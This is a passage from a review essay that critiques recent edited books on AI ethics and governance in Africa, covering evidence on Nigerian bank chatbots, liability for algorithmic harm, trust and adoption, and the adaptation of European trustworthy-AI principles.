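The editors still cite some sources of this kind. They quote a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which Africa, Oceania and the poorer Asian markets together would get $1.2 trillion, or about 8%. They take this as a sign that AI in Africa is at an early stage. The forecast alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because small economies would gain fewer dollars even if they used AI as much as large ones did.

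Their argument about dependency is more useful for the LDCs. They reason that a government that relies on foreign partners and technology firms for its AI will find it harder to write its own policy, and risks adopting the firms' values along with their products. This adds a political concern to the usual ones about price and data. The argument is plausible, but the introduction gives no example of a policy that a supplier shaped, and one good example would support it better than the general pattern does.

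### Better evidence, fewer poor countries

Several chapters use kinds of evidence that the 2020 paper lacked. Stahl, Tonii Leach, Oluyinka Oyeniji and Ogoh examine how North African governments' AI strategies frame and address ethical issues. A strategy can be vague or go unfunded, but examining the 32 countries' plans in the same way would have given the 2020 paper direct evidence of those countries' priorities.

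Wakunuma worked with Favour Borokini and Akintoye on a study of the chatbots used by Nigeria's commercial banks. They found that most of the chatbots present themselves as female. They argue that this reinforces stereotypes about women, and they make recommendations to designers and policymakers. Their method would transfer easily from banking to health, the subject of SDG 3. For example, a researcher could list the health apps in use in Malawi and record which languages they offer and where they send the data. That would replace some of the general entries in a SWOT table with facts that a ministry could check.

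Chinasa Okolo, Kehinde Aruleba and George Obaido argue that an algorithm can't be accountable for harm because it is not a legal entity, so liability has to fall on the organisations that use and deploy it. This principle is simple but hard to apply in an LDC. If a health worker follows bad advice from an app, the organisation that deployed the app may be the ministry, while the company that could correct the fault is abroad. A contract could divide the liability between them in advance, if the ministry has the lawyers and bargaining power to insist on it.

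Ruttkamp-Bloem also thinks that African governments face a partly false choice between growing quickly through AI and taking time over its ethics. Her reasoning is that people adopt a technology fully only if they trust it, and without full adoption the economic gains don't arrive. If she is right, the ethical problems Wakunuma and colleagues looked for in 2020 would limit the health benefits of AI, as well as being a separate concern.

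The claim about trust is probably too strong as a general law. People also use things they distrust when they have no alternative, and a mother with only one health worker in reach has little alternative. Take-up would then be weak evidence that a system deserved trust. Her more practical proposal is that AI ethics rules should scale with a country's "AI readiness", which depends on things as basic as electricity, schooling and internet access. A small regulator could begin with a few rules it can enforce.

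None of the book's first four chapters cites the 2020 paper, including the introduction, which Wakunuma co-wrote. The introduction does cite the 2021 paper on the Global South, which suggests that she and her co-editors found its argument about values more useful than the 2020 paper's ranking of goals. The book covers Africa as a whole, and its two chapters on single countries are about Kenya and Nigeria, neither of which is an LDC. The book's questions are better than the 2020 paper's, but the poorest countries are no longer the focus.

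### Adapting a European framework

The same three editors and Ogoh then produced a second open-access book, *Trustworthy AI* (Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues, 2025). It is built around the seven principles in the European Commission expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI, beginning with human agency and oversight. Northumbria University's record of the book links it to SDG 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, rather than SDG 3, on health. This is minor evidence, but it fits the move from health to governance in Wakunuma's work.

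Using a European list as the frame is a little surprising after a book that warned against imposing the North's principles on Africa, but there is a practical case for it. Companies that sell in Europe already know these guidelines, so an African regulator who asks for changes to them may have more success than one who proposes an entirely new set. However, the European list still sets the agenda, and anyone who wants to include something it leaves out has to argue for adding it.

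Wakunuma is the first author of a chapter that makes such an argument, "Decoloniality as an Essential Trustworthy AI Requirement". Decoloniality means undoing the unequal power and habits of thought that colonial rule left behind. Calling it a requirement is more ambitious than listing it as a concern, as a SWOT analysis would, because a system can fail a requirement. Officials would also need a way to test for it. For health AI, they might ask whether the country could change supplier within a year and whether local clinicians helped decide what counts as a good answer.
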